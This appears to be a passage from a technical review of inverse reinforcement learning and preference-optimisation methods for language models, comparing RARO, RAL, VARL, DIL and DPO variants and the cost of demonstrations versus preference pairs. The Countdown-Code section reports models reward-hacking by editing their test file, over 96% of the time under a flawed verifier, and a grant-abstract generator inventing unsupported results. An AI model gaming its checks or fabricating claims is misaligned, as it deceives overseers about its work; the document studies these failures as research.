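The translation result is the hardest to explain away, because inverse soft-Q learning used the same data as SFT and only slightly more computation, and the gain was several times the difference between SFT runs. This is good evidence that the extra term in the loss helps. But the method does not train on the model's own text or use a separate reward model, so the result is only weak evidence that a model should infer the demonstrator's goal and practise achieving it.

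The evidence for on-policy inverse RL is weaker. Self-Rewarding PPO's gains on IFEval do not depend on a judge's preferences, and PARED improved on SFT with two models. Both results suggest that a model can improve with further training after SFT without new preference labels. But neither isolates what the demonstrations contributed to the reward, and each PARED result comes from a single training run.

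A cleaner test would give SFT the same advantages. The SFT model could answer the extra prompts and then train on its own answers, which would use the same prompts and a similar amount of sampling without any reward. The developer would use held-out data to choose the number of SFT passes, repeat each method with several random seeds, and have people compare the final models' responses at similar lengths. Demonstrations written by people would also help, since language models wrote the demonstrations in both the summarisation experiment and the PARED study.

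The most informative control would shuffle the discriminator's labels, so that they no longer show which responses are demonstrations. Training would use the same prompts, features and computation, but the reward would contain no information about the demonstrator. Any remaining improvement could not have come from inverse RL.

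## Experiments that learn to reason from reference answers alone

Datasets of hard problems often give the final answer to each question but none of the working, so SFT on them trains a model to answer immediately. A learned reward can score the final answer and let the model work out its own reasoning, which makes this the most promising setting for inverse RL. But reasoning before answering usually helps on hard problems, so a model trained this way might beat SFT whatever reward it used, which makes the results harder to interpret.

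### Cloning the answer and leaving the reasoning free

Write $z$ for the reasoning that comes before an answer $a$. The probability that a reasoning model gives this answer is

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because it covers every possible line of reasoning. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) give this as their reason for using inverse RL in *Escaping the Verifier*. But a simpler method avoids the sum without a discriminator. The model writes some reasoning $z$, and its reward is $\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$, the log-probability it then gives to the reference answer $a^*$.

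The average of this reward is never higher than the logarithm of the sum. Suppose two lines of reasoning are equally likely, and the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. Its overall probability is 0.5, with a logarithm of −0.69, while the average reward is −1.20. If training makes the model always choose the first line, both numbers rise to −0.11. The gradient has two parts:

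$$\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

The first part makes helpful reasoning more likely, and the second is ordinary SFT on the answer, given the reasoning. The method is still behaviour cloning, because it maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations and infers no separate reward. Its results therefore show how much a model can gain from reasoning without inverse RL.

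Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested this reward and the plain probability of the reference answer on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model always picks its most likely token.

| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
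|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no reasoning | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| RL with a verifier | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Log-probability reward | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| Probability reward | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |

Both likelihood rewards matched RL with a verifier and far outperformed SFT. But when the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, the log-probability reward trailed RL with a verifier by 7 to 13 points, while the probability reward stayed within about 2 points of it.

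On long answers, such as written proofs, the method did not improve on SFT. Llama's reasoning on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and the reference proofs ended up about as likely as after SFT. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter reasoning went with a higher likelihood at the start of training, so the reward favoured dropping it. Penalising short reasoning preserved the reasoning but made the results worse. The plain probability reward failed because the probability of a long answer is too small to learn from. At the starting model's average log-probability of −1.29 per token, a 200-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-112}$.

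These tests on long answers measured only likelihood, so they do not show whether a reader would have found the answers better. In earlier work, a related method eventually beat SFT on long answers, but it trained for about ten times as long.

### One model as both policy and critic

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov introduce Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), which uses a single language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers. The critic receives the policy's answer and the expert's, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. Reinforcement learning trains both roles in the same batch.

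In the mathematics experiments, the critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for a mistake, so a tie gives the highest expected reward unless the critic's chance of being right is above 55%. The policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. Cai and colleagues compare answers in pairs because a critic that sees one answer at a time has to guess once the policy is good, which makes the reward noisy. Half of the critic's examples come from earlier versions of the policy. Without them, the policy cycled through old tricks that the critic no longer detected.

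They tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models, which their developer had not trained to reason at length. Each Countdown puzzle gives four numbers and a target of 24, and DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems. For poetry, the experts were human poets, and GPT-5 picked the better poem in each pair. Ties were not counted separately. The table gives accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath and the win rate against the human poem for poetry, all in percent.

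| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| SFT with reasoning added by the original model | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RL with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO beat every other method that did not use a verifier, but its lead over SFT on Countdown depended on how many tokens the model could write. SFT scored 40.7% at every limit because it does not reason. RARO scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens and 40.9% with 512, about the same as SFT, and it took the lead only at higher limits. The learned reward taught the model to search by trying combinations and rejecting those that missed 24, and nearly all of the benefit came from that search.

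The critic remained useful after training. For the largest model, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4% when the critic chose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament. Training on old answers keeps the critic able to recognise poor ones, which may be why, unlike GAIL's discriminator, it did not end up merely guessing.

RARO is also sensitive to design changes. With the smallest model, it scored 41.3% on DeepMath, but removing either the critic's reasoning or the old answers lowered its score to about that of SFT. Without reasoning, the critic output a tie every time. Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step of RL with a verifier, and RARO needed more steps.

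### Whether a discriminator can teach correctness

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a discriminator for what a verifier misses. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two scores:

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf 1[\,y\text{ passes the verifier}\,]\cdot D(x,y)$$

A wrong answer gets a reward of zero, and a correct answer gets a higher reward the more it resembles a demonstration. This works only if the discriminator's score is a probability. With log-odds, a correct answer with $D=0.2$ would get a reward of −1.39, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer.

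In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to fix faulty Python programs from 22,000 human corrections. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. A model trained by RL with the verifier alone was similarly accurate but tended to rewrite whole programs.

Another experiment used Countdown-Code, where the model solves a number puzzle in one file and can cheat by editing the file that tests its solution. Training with VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. The discriminator achieved this even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. When training instead used the flawed verifier with an ordinary KL penalty, the model cheated more than 96% of the time.

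Damani and colleagues also trained with the discriminator's score alone, which is adversarial imitation with reasoning. On bug fixing, this kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy, and it barely helped on Countdown-Code. They conclude that the style of an edit is easier to learn from demonstrations than its correctness. But their discriminator was the same size as the policy, and they trained for only one pass over the data.

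### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, reached the opposite result by training longer and using larger discriminators. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), uses the usual adversarial loop, with separate language models as the generator and the discriminator.

The judge reads the question and one final answer, but not the reasoning. It outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and $D(x,y)$ is the probability it gives to A. Its training uses the same cross-entropy loss as GAIL's discriminator.

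The generator's reward is $D(x,y)$ for a response in the required format and zero otherwise. GRPO then makes the higher-scoring responses, including their reasoning, more likely.

Bou and colleagues use an update gate to prevent the judge from becoming so accurate that it scores every generated answer close to zero, as can happen with GAIL. They track a running average of the judge's accuracy and skip its updates while that average is above a threshold, which is 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. After 20 or 50 skips in a row, depending on the task, they update the judge anyway.

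When a question has only one right answer, imitating the reference answer is the same as answering correctly. If the generator is right with probability $p$, a perfect judge gives the right answer a score of $1/(1+p)$ and any wrong answer zero. The right answer scores 0.91 when $p=0.1$ and 0.53 when $p=0.9$, so the reward still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as the generator improves.

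Bou and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with known solutions and used the verifier only for evaluation. The generators were Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched on. They multiplied four-digit numbers, solved Countdown-Code puzzles, and worked out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. SFT trained the same models to answer without thinking. All scores are out of 100.

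| Training | Multiplication, 0.6 billion parameters | Countdown-Code, 1.7 billion | Chemical formulas, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| RL with a verifier | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| RL with verifier × judge | 92.5 | 85.4 | 77.6 |
| RAL, judge as large as the generator | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9 (4 billion) | 87.8 (32 billion) | 81.6 (32 billion) |

The Countdown-Code scores are average rewards, and a solution that the program can read but that fails the test earns 0.2. SFT's score of 44.9 therefore means it solved between 31% and 45% of the puzzles.

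With the 32-billion-parameter judge, RAL overtook both verifier-based methods on Countdown-Code after 4,000 training steps. Its final lead was only 2 points, and the 95% intervals overlapped. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the baselines and reported each method's best score on the evaluation questions, which favours longer runs. The safer conclusion is that RAL matched the verifier-based methods.

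The chemical formulas are an exception, because SFT, without any reasoning, beat the best RAL run by 13 points and RL with a verifier by 27. The model could evidently learn to go straight from the notation to the formula, and every method that had to discover its own reasoning did worse. RAL's lead over RL with a verifier may come from partial credit. If a generator is right 10% of the time, all eight of its attempts at a question are wrong 43% of the time. The verifier then gives them all the same score, while the judge can still give a near miss more reward than the other wrong answers.

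The method needs slightly more than reference answers. The judge's prompt for Countdown-Code also includes the rules for a valid solution and whether the generator changed the test file. In multiplication, a program can verify the generator's answer by comparing it with the reference answer. Training also went through the 20,000 multiplication questions about 19 times, so the judge could have memorised some of the answers. These experiments show that a judge can recover a known reward, but a developer would not need a judge for these tasks.

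Countdown-Code is the better test, because each puzzle can have many solutions and a string comparison would reject most of them. It is also harder for adversarial imitation. If the expert always writes 2×3×4 to make 24 from 2, 3 and 4, a perfect judge would give the equally correct 4×3×2 a score of zero. Bou and colleagues suggest that such differences between correct answers may be why their judge stayed better than chance on this task. The generator still improved, so the judge must have learned something closer to correctness than to the expert's habits.

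### How large the judge has to be

Judge size mattered most on Countdown-Code. Small judges stopped helping or made the generator worse. The 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the verifier, and only the 32-billion-parameter judge, about 19 times the size of the generator, matched it. In multiplication, judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were enough. Larger judges' scores also more closely tracked how far a wrong answer was from the right one.

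This differs from Swamy and colleagues' finding that a small reward model ranked summaries about as well as a large one, probably because the tasks differ. Bou and colleagues' judge has to determine, without writing out any working, whether an expression reaches its target, while a summary's quality may be obvious at a glance. RARO's critic avoids some of this difficulty because it reasons first and is given the expert's answer.

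RAL improved on SFT even when its judge was the same size as its generator, so judge size cannot fully explain why RAL succeeded on Countdown-Code where Damani and colleagues' discriminator had barely helped. RAL had also generated about 2 million responses by step 4,000, compared with about 120,000 in the earlier experiment. The starting models and prompts differed too, and nobody yet knows which of these differences was decisive.

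### Grant abstracts and human scientists

Bou and colleagues then tried tasks without a verifier. In the first, they prompted the generator for a plausible research abstract and used 5,000 reference abstracts, all biomedical. When a fixed model, Claude Haiku 4.5, supplied the reward, 125 of the generator's final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, although Haiku's prompt included the information that the real abstracts were medical. Wiliński and colleagues' frozen discriminators had a similar weakness. With a judge that trained alongside it, the generator learned to write varied biomedical abstracts. SFT would probably have taught it to write about biomedicine too, but Bou and colleagues did not run SFT on this task.

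The larger test used about 20,000 abstracts of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A 32-billion-parameter generator wrote an abstract from each title, and a 235-billion-parameter model was the judge. Scientists with a biomedical PhD, or studying for one, saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and tried to pick the generated one. Five language models did the same. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which they mistakenly picked the real abstract, with 95% intervals where available. They would be wrong 50% of the time by guessing.

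| Source of the generated abstract | Scientists | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55 ± 9 | 35 ± 8 |
| The same generator before RAL | 44 | at most 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 ± 9 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 ± 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 ± 7 | 0 |
| SFT | – | 4 |

The scientists could not tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. But the generator was already ahead of the other models before training, and its rise from 44% to 55% is small given the width of the intervals. The language models' results are stronger evidence that RAL changed the text, and are the only ones that include SFT.

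Sounding real is a limited goal for a grant abstract. One of RAL's abstracts on kidney injury reports that preliminary studies in mice had succeeded, although the generator had only a title to work from. The judge rewards such claims because real abstracts make them, and it cannot check whether they are true. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the generator and the judge real research results.

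### Gains that do not need reasoning

Energy-based fine-tuning provides a check on how much training on the model's own text can achieve when the model does not reason. Jelassi and colleagues stop at many points in a reference text and have the model write several continuations of 8 tokens from each. A frozen copy of the starting model turns every continuation into a vector of features, $\phi$. Leaving out some rescaling, the reward for continuation $\hat y_j$ is

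$$r_j=2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y^*)-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_k)$$

where $y^*$ is the reference continuation and $n$ is the number of samples. The first term rewards similarity to the reference, and the second discourages the model from repeating itself. If a continuation's features have a product of 0.8 with the reference's and 0.5 on average with those of the other samples, its reward is 0.6.

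A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on programming questions, with a reward computed from reference solutions, scored 54.8% on coding benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for SFT and 53.5% for RL with unit tests. On raw code without tests, the same method scored 54.8% and SFT 50.4%. The method beat SFT in both cases without any reasoning step. A 7-billion-parameter feature network worked no better than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. This contrast with RAL is less surprising than it looks, because the feature network only measures similarity to a reference and does not have to classify answers as right or wrong.

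### Separating the reward from the reasoning

The methods in this section differ from SFT in two ways that an experiment could vary independently.

| | Maximises the likelihood of the reference answer | Maximises a learned judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | SFT | Adversarial imitation without reasoning |
| Reasons first | Likelihood reward | RARO, RAL |

Most of the headline comparisons are between SFT and methods in the opposite corner of the table, which differ from it in both row and column. Comparing methods within the bottom row isolates the effect of inverse RL. The missing baseline for RAL is therefore a likelihood reward with the same generator, questions, number of responses and room to reason.

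Cai and colleagues ran such a baseline. On DeepMath with the largest model, accuracy rose from 42.3% with SFT to 49.3% with the likelihood reward and 57.5% with RARO. At face value, a little under half of RARO's gain over SFT came from reasoning and the rest from the critic.

However, Cai and colleagues' likelihood baseline may have been weak. It fell 17 points short of RL with a verifier, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues' version matched RL with a verifier on similar problems with a model from the same family. Cai and colleagues describe their version as a change to the reward function, and if they left out the supervised half of the gradient, the model never trained directly on the answers. They also set a floor on the log-probability reward, so all reasoning that gave the expert's answer a log-probability below −10 earned the same score. This may have contributed to the 2.2% on Countdown,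 although their other variant had no floor and did no better. RARO trailed RL with a verifier by 3 to 10 points, so if a well-built likelihood reward matched RL with a verifier on these tasks, it would beat RARO without a critic.

The case for a learned judge is stronger for long, open-ended answers. A model can't predict the exact words of someone else's poem, however much it plans, so a likelihood reward does little to reward reasoning there. A learned judge can reward a different poem that is just as good. This fits RARO's 25.0% against 3.9% for the likelihood reward. The grant abstracts would be a good test of all four combinations, with scientists comparing the results, because the abstracts are long and string comparison can't score them.

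## Experiments on offline methods with and without preference pairs

A developer who doesn't want to generate text during training can fit the model to a fixed set of responses. Data is then the main expense, and the main decision is whether to pay for comparisons between responses. Sun and van der Schaar argue that demonstrations can replace comparisons. Direct imitation learning (DIL), by Xiao and colleagues, keeps the comparisons but changes the loss. Both groups present their methods as avoiding problems with preference data, though not the same problems.

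### Three ways to avoid preferences

A method can avoid preferences in three senses. It may not need anyone to judge which responses are better. Its loss may score each response separately, so the data don't have to come in pairs. Or it may drop the Bradley-Terry assumption.

| Method | Needs judgements of quality? | Loss compares two responses? | Assumes Bradley-Terry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | no | no | no |
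| Discriminator reward | no | no | no |
| SPIN | no | yes | in form only |
| DPO with demonstrations chosen and the model's own responses rejected | no | yes | in form only |
| KTO | yes | no | no |
| DIL | yes | no | no |
| IPO | yes | yes | no |
| DPO on preference pairs | yes | yes | yes |

SPIN and DPO with model-written rejections use the Bradley-Terry formula, but they always treat the demonstration as the preferred response, so the formula only helps to separate the demonstrator's text from the model's. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from unpaired responses labelled good or bad, according to *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026). IPO (identity preference optimization) uses squared error to fit the gap between two responses to a fixed target. DIL's data come in pairs, but its loss is the sum of one term for the chosen response and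 another for the rejected one, so the total loss would stay the same if the rejected responses were shuffled among the pairs, with each response keeping its own prompt.

### GPT-4's demonstrations and older preference data

Sun and van der Schaar tested their argument for learning from demonstrations on the harmless and helpful parts of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 generated the demonstrations, including 42,700 for helpfulness. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the harmlessness data and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the helpfulness data.

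The experiments included SFT on the demonstrations, SFT on HH-RLHF's chosen responses, DPO on the original preference pairs, and DPO on pairs in which the demonstration was chosen and the untrained student's response was rejected. Public reward models scored the results. DPO with demonstrations beat DPO with the original pairs on both tasks, while SFT on the chosen responses barely helped.

SFT on demonstrations scored higher than GPT-4 on harmlessness but lower on helpfulness. Sun and van der Schaar argue that SFT did well on harmlessness because harmless answers come in only a few kinds, so a mode-covering loss does little damage. GPT-4 also left some harmful test prompts unanswered, which may have affected its score.

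GPT-4 wrote better responses than the models that generated the preference pairs, and the two SFT runs suggest that this difference in quality mattered a lot. Both runs trained the model to imitate single responses with the same loss, but the model improved much only when it imitated GPT-4's. A fairer test would have GPT-4 write demonstrations for one student and label pairs of responses for another, at equal cost.

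How well DPO with model-written rejections works also depends on the starting model. In Wiliński and colleagues' later experiments, it helped Qwen only after SFT.

### A reward that recognises the author

Sun and van der Schaar then built a reward from the demonstrations, and had to stop it from favouring the demonstrator's mannerisms over quality.

Suppose responses vary in just two independent ways: whether they are safe, and whether they have a sentence rhythm typical of the demonstrator.

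| Author | Safe | Has the rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 40% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 80% | 2% |
| Demonstrator | 95% | 60% |

A perfect discriminator's log-odds then give each feature the following reward.

| Discriminator separates | Reward for safety | Reward for rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from the initial model's responses | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Demonstrations from the fine-tuned model's responses | 1.6 | 4.3 |
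| The fine-tuned model's responses from the initial model's | 1.8 | 0.7 |

When demonstrations are the positive examples, responses get more reward for the rhythm than for safety. Using the fine-tuned model's responses as the negative examples makes this worse, because they are already much closer to the demonstrations in safety. Sun and van der Schaar instead leave the demonstrations out of the discriminator's data and contrast the fine-tuned model's responses with the initial model's, so the reward reflects what the fine-tuned model learned from the demonstrations.

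The remedy removes only the habits the student did not copy. If fine-tuning had raised the rhythm from 1% to 50%, its reward would be 4.6, far above the 1.8 for safety. A perfect version of this discriminator also gives, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the initial model's. That is the reward in Self-Rewarding PPO, so here too the reward extrapolates from SFT and adds no new information about the demonstrator.

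The remedy scored higher under public reward models than both discriminators trained on raw demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar then used best-of-N to compare it with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF's preference pairs, with GPT-4 judging the selected responses. Each cell gives the percentage of wins, ties and losses for the first method named.

| Comparison | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
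| Demonstration reward against preference reward | 42.2, 35.1, 22.7 | 31.8, 29.8, 38.3 |
| Demonstration reward against SFT alone | 67.7, 14.7, 17.6 | 93.2, 3.9, 2.9 |
| Preference reward against SFT alone | 48.6, 26.0, 25.4 | 94.3, 3.6, 2.1 |

The demonstration reward was clearly better on harmlessness and somewhat worse on helpfulness, though Sun and van der Schaar say that the two rewards perform equally well. On helpfulness, both beat SFT more than 93% of the time, so a developer could get most of the benefit of selecting among many samples without any preference comparisons. However, the judge was the model that had written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured the reward derived from them.

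The subject of the demonstrations also matters. Zeng, Liu and colleagues learned a reward from helpful dialogues. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 37.3% to 79.6% on chat and from 74.1% to 87.9% on reasoning, but it was no better than chance on safety. Sun and van der Schaar's reward did best on harmlessness, for which they had collected thousands of demonstrations.

### DIL on benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback with DIL and seven other offline losses, then tested them on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The table includes six of the other losses, and its averages cover all six benchmarks.

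| Training | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, average | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28.1 | 33.3 | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 33.0 | 38.7 | 37.9 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 33.0 | 22.7 | 34.4 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 32.8 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| KTO | 36.6 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| SLiC | 33.7 | 32.2 | 48.8 | 38.7 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 33.9 | 46.9 | 38.8 |
| DIL | 32.2 | 35.6 | 49.0 | 40.5 |

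DIL has the best average on Llama and is level with KTO on Mistral. Much of its lead over DPO comes from GSM8K. Without that benchmark, DIL is less than one point ahead of the next-best method on either model. Xiao and colleagues also compared DIL's default squared-error loss with the logistic and unnormalised-KL forms on four benchmarks and two models, and the default was best in only one of the eight cases.

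They also trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF dialogues and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with the dataset's chosen responses, picking a winner each time. DIL won 65.0% of comparisons and DPO won 59.4%. A perfect imitator of the chosen responses would win half. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DIL's results imply that its starting model, which had already gone through SFT on the chosen responses, would win about 40%. DIL therefore moved well past the distribution it should imitate in theory, as expected when rejected responses stand in for the reference model.

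Zhao and colleagues found smaller differences on agent tasks. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, a Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 61.8 after SFT, 62.8 with a DPO-based method and 63.7 with DIL. Scores for their variants of DIL differed by 0.5 to 0.8 points between runs on these tasks, so the gap between DPO and DIL may be partly due to chance.

### When chosen responses become less likely

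Xiao and colleagues attribute DIL's mathematics scores to a smaller drop in the likelihood of the chosen responses during training. On Mistral, DPO and SimPO widened the likelihood gap between chosen and rejected responses, but both steadily made the chosen responses less likely. DIL reduced their likelihood the least.

The losses explain how this can happen. Suppose the model gives the chosen response the same probability as the reference model does, and the rejected response a fifth of its reference probability. Halving both probabilities leaves DPO's loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on their ratio. DIL's squared-error loss rises from −0.98 to −0.50, so training with it discourages the change. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which nobody has checked. For a mathematics problem, many of those could be wrong.

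Results from other losses support this explanation. SLiC and CPO both include an SFT term, which helps keep the chosen response likely, and both scored above the starting model on GSM8K. SPIN, which uses DPO's loss, lowered GSM8K accuracy from 39.9% to 24.8% in Zeng, Liu and colleagues' experiments. KTO fits less well, since it improved Mistral's score but lowered Llama's. None of these studies varied the likelihood of the chosen responses while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence is only correlational.

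### Eight losses with equal tuning

New losses often look better than DPO in the papers that introduce them. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested eight losses with the same data, training stages and hyperparameter search. For each loss they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise and depend on the gap between two responses. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are pointwise and score each response separately.

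Most of the advantages over DPO disappeared. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, all eight methods won between 87% and 93% of comparisons with reference summaries, and at most 1% were ties. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, the pairwise losses scored 19.0 to 21.5 and the pointwise ones 13.5 to 17.3 on ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests for which a language model grades the responses. The two groups separated in the same way with Mistral-7B.

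A pairwise loss gains nothing from raising or lowering both responses together. Xiao and colleagues consider this a flaw, but Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation treats it as an advantage. A pointwise loss keeps pushing chosen responses up and rejected ones down even when the model already ranks them correctly, which uses capacity that could go to harder pairs. On this account, the choice of loss matters little when the task is so easy that the model has capacity to spare, or so hard that it cannot learn the difficult pairs anyway.

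Gorbatovski and colleagues tested NCA, which is closely related to DIL, but not DIL itself. With $\beta=1$, NCA's loss is the logistic form of DIL, except that both responses in each pair stand in for the reference model, instead of only the rejected one. NCA scored 15.1 on ArenaHard and DPO scored 19.0. DIL could still do better, because using only rejected responses pushes the model further.

Both groups may be right, but about different uses. Xiao and colleagues trained on general chat and tested mathematics, so preserving existing skills mattered, whereas ArenaHard measures how well a model answers users' requests. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that pairwise losses matched or beat pointwise ones when they trained Qwen models directly on mathematics, so that the training data covered the skill being tested.

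Tuning had a larger effect than the choice of loss. ASFT had no $\beta$, and adding and tuning one raised its win rate on the summaries by 43.4 points. Xiao and colleagues tuned their baselines, but Sun and van der Schaar used the same settings for SFT and DPO. That can put one method at a disadvantage, since Gorbatovski and colleagues searched learning rates for DPO that were several times lower than those for SFT. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that validation loss is a poor guide to DPO's best settings, and recommended tuning for each model, dataset and evaluation.

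In one of the runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues, SFT on UltraFeedback alone gave Llama 3.1 8B a length-adjusted score of 6.7 on AlpacaEval. A further stage of DPO on preference pairs from the same dataset raised the score to 23.4. The second stage added training time as well as information about rejected responses. Language models supplied both the preference labels and the evaluation.

### Training on demonstrations and pairs together

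A developer who has both demonstrations and preference data can use them together. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared RLHF with AIHF, which fits one reward to both.

Their analysis of a model that can represent any policy shows the difference. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. Of 100 demonstrations, 90 give A, but B wins four of five comparisons. RLHF multiplies the odds from the two sources, $9\times\tfrac14=2.25$, so the model writes A 69% of the time. AIHF pools the counts, which gives A 91 out of 105, so the model writes A 87% of the time. The five comparisons, which could easily be noise, have much less influence under AIHF.

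Pooling makes sense if demonstrations and comparisons are equally good evidence about the same question. If most demonstrators share a mistake, the few comparisons may be the only sign of it, and they barely affect the AIHF model unless the developer gives demonstrations less weight. Pooling also prevents the two sources from reinforcing each other. If both favoured A by 9 to 1, a model trained with RLHF would write A 99% of the time, while one trained with AIHF would write it 90% of the time.

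Li, Zeng and colleagues first trained Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. A public reward model scored AIHF above RLHF at several ratios of demonstrations to preference pairs. The demonstrations were 10,000 chosen responses from the preference dataset, so the experiment tests two uses of similar data more than it tests two independent sources of data.

The next experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations and 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. AIHF did best on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A simpler offline version, which adds an SFT loss to DPO, also beat the baseline labelled RLHF. That baseline was Zephyr-7B-beta, a public model already trained with DPO, so the result is weak evidence about RL.

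An added SFT loss does not always help. When Gorbatovski and colleagues included one in ORPO's preference stage, the AlpacaEval score fell from 24.1 to 13.4. They used chosen responses from the same dataset for the SFT term, whereas Li, Zeng and colleagues used separate demonstrations and measured knowledge and reasoning. An SFT term may preserve those abilities while slowing the effect of preference training on the model's answers.

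### What demonstrations and pairs cost

With a fixed budget, spending more on demonstrations leaves less money for comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied this trade-off in more than 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. They split totals of 100 to 20,000 examples between SFT and DPO in different proportions. For each task, both kinds of data came from the same type of source, either people or language models, which removes part of the confound in Sun and van der Schaar's experiments.

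Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more examples, the best results usually came from using a larger share of them as preference pairs after some SFT. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT.

Removing SFT worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered without showing its working, and 10,000 preference pairs did not teach it the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before preference training improved results on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%. Gorbatovski and colleagues likewise found that with 5% to 10% of UltraChat, roughly 10,000 to 21,000 dialogues, their preference methods reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with the full dataset.

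These proportions assume that a demonstration costs as much as a pair. Raghavendra and colleagues also estimated actual prices, taking those for human annotation from two earlier projects.

| Source | One demonstration | One preference label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, at February 2025 prices | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |
| Human annotators | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.67 |

At these prices, 10,000 human demonstrations cost $5,000 to $10,000 and 10,000 human preference labels cost $6,700. The demonstration estimate is low for expert work. If a lawyer who charges $120 an hour takes 40 minutes to write a good answer and five minutes to compare two drafts, the demonstration costs $80 and the comparison $10. Raghavendra and colleagues simulated cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. They found that, beyond small budgets, more SFT was worthwhile only when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

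### The four claimed advantages

These results allow a firmer judgement of Sun and van der Schaar's four reasons for preferring demonstrations.

Their claim that demonstrations are less noisy holds for GPT-4's responses compared with HH-RLHF's, but not for demonstrations in general. When Raghavendra and colleagues used the same kind of source for demonstrations and preference pairs, they found that most of a large budget was better spent on preference pairs, so noise in the labels evidently did not cancel out the pairs' value.

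The cost advantage applies only to responses that already exist. Even with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost about twice as much as a preference label, and the gap is likely to be wider with experts. Since SFT does best when there are fewer than 1,000 examples, it still makes sense to buy demonstrations first.

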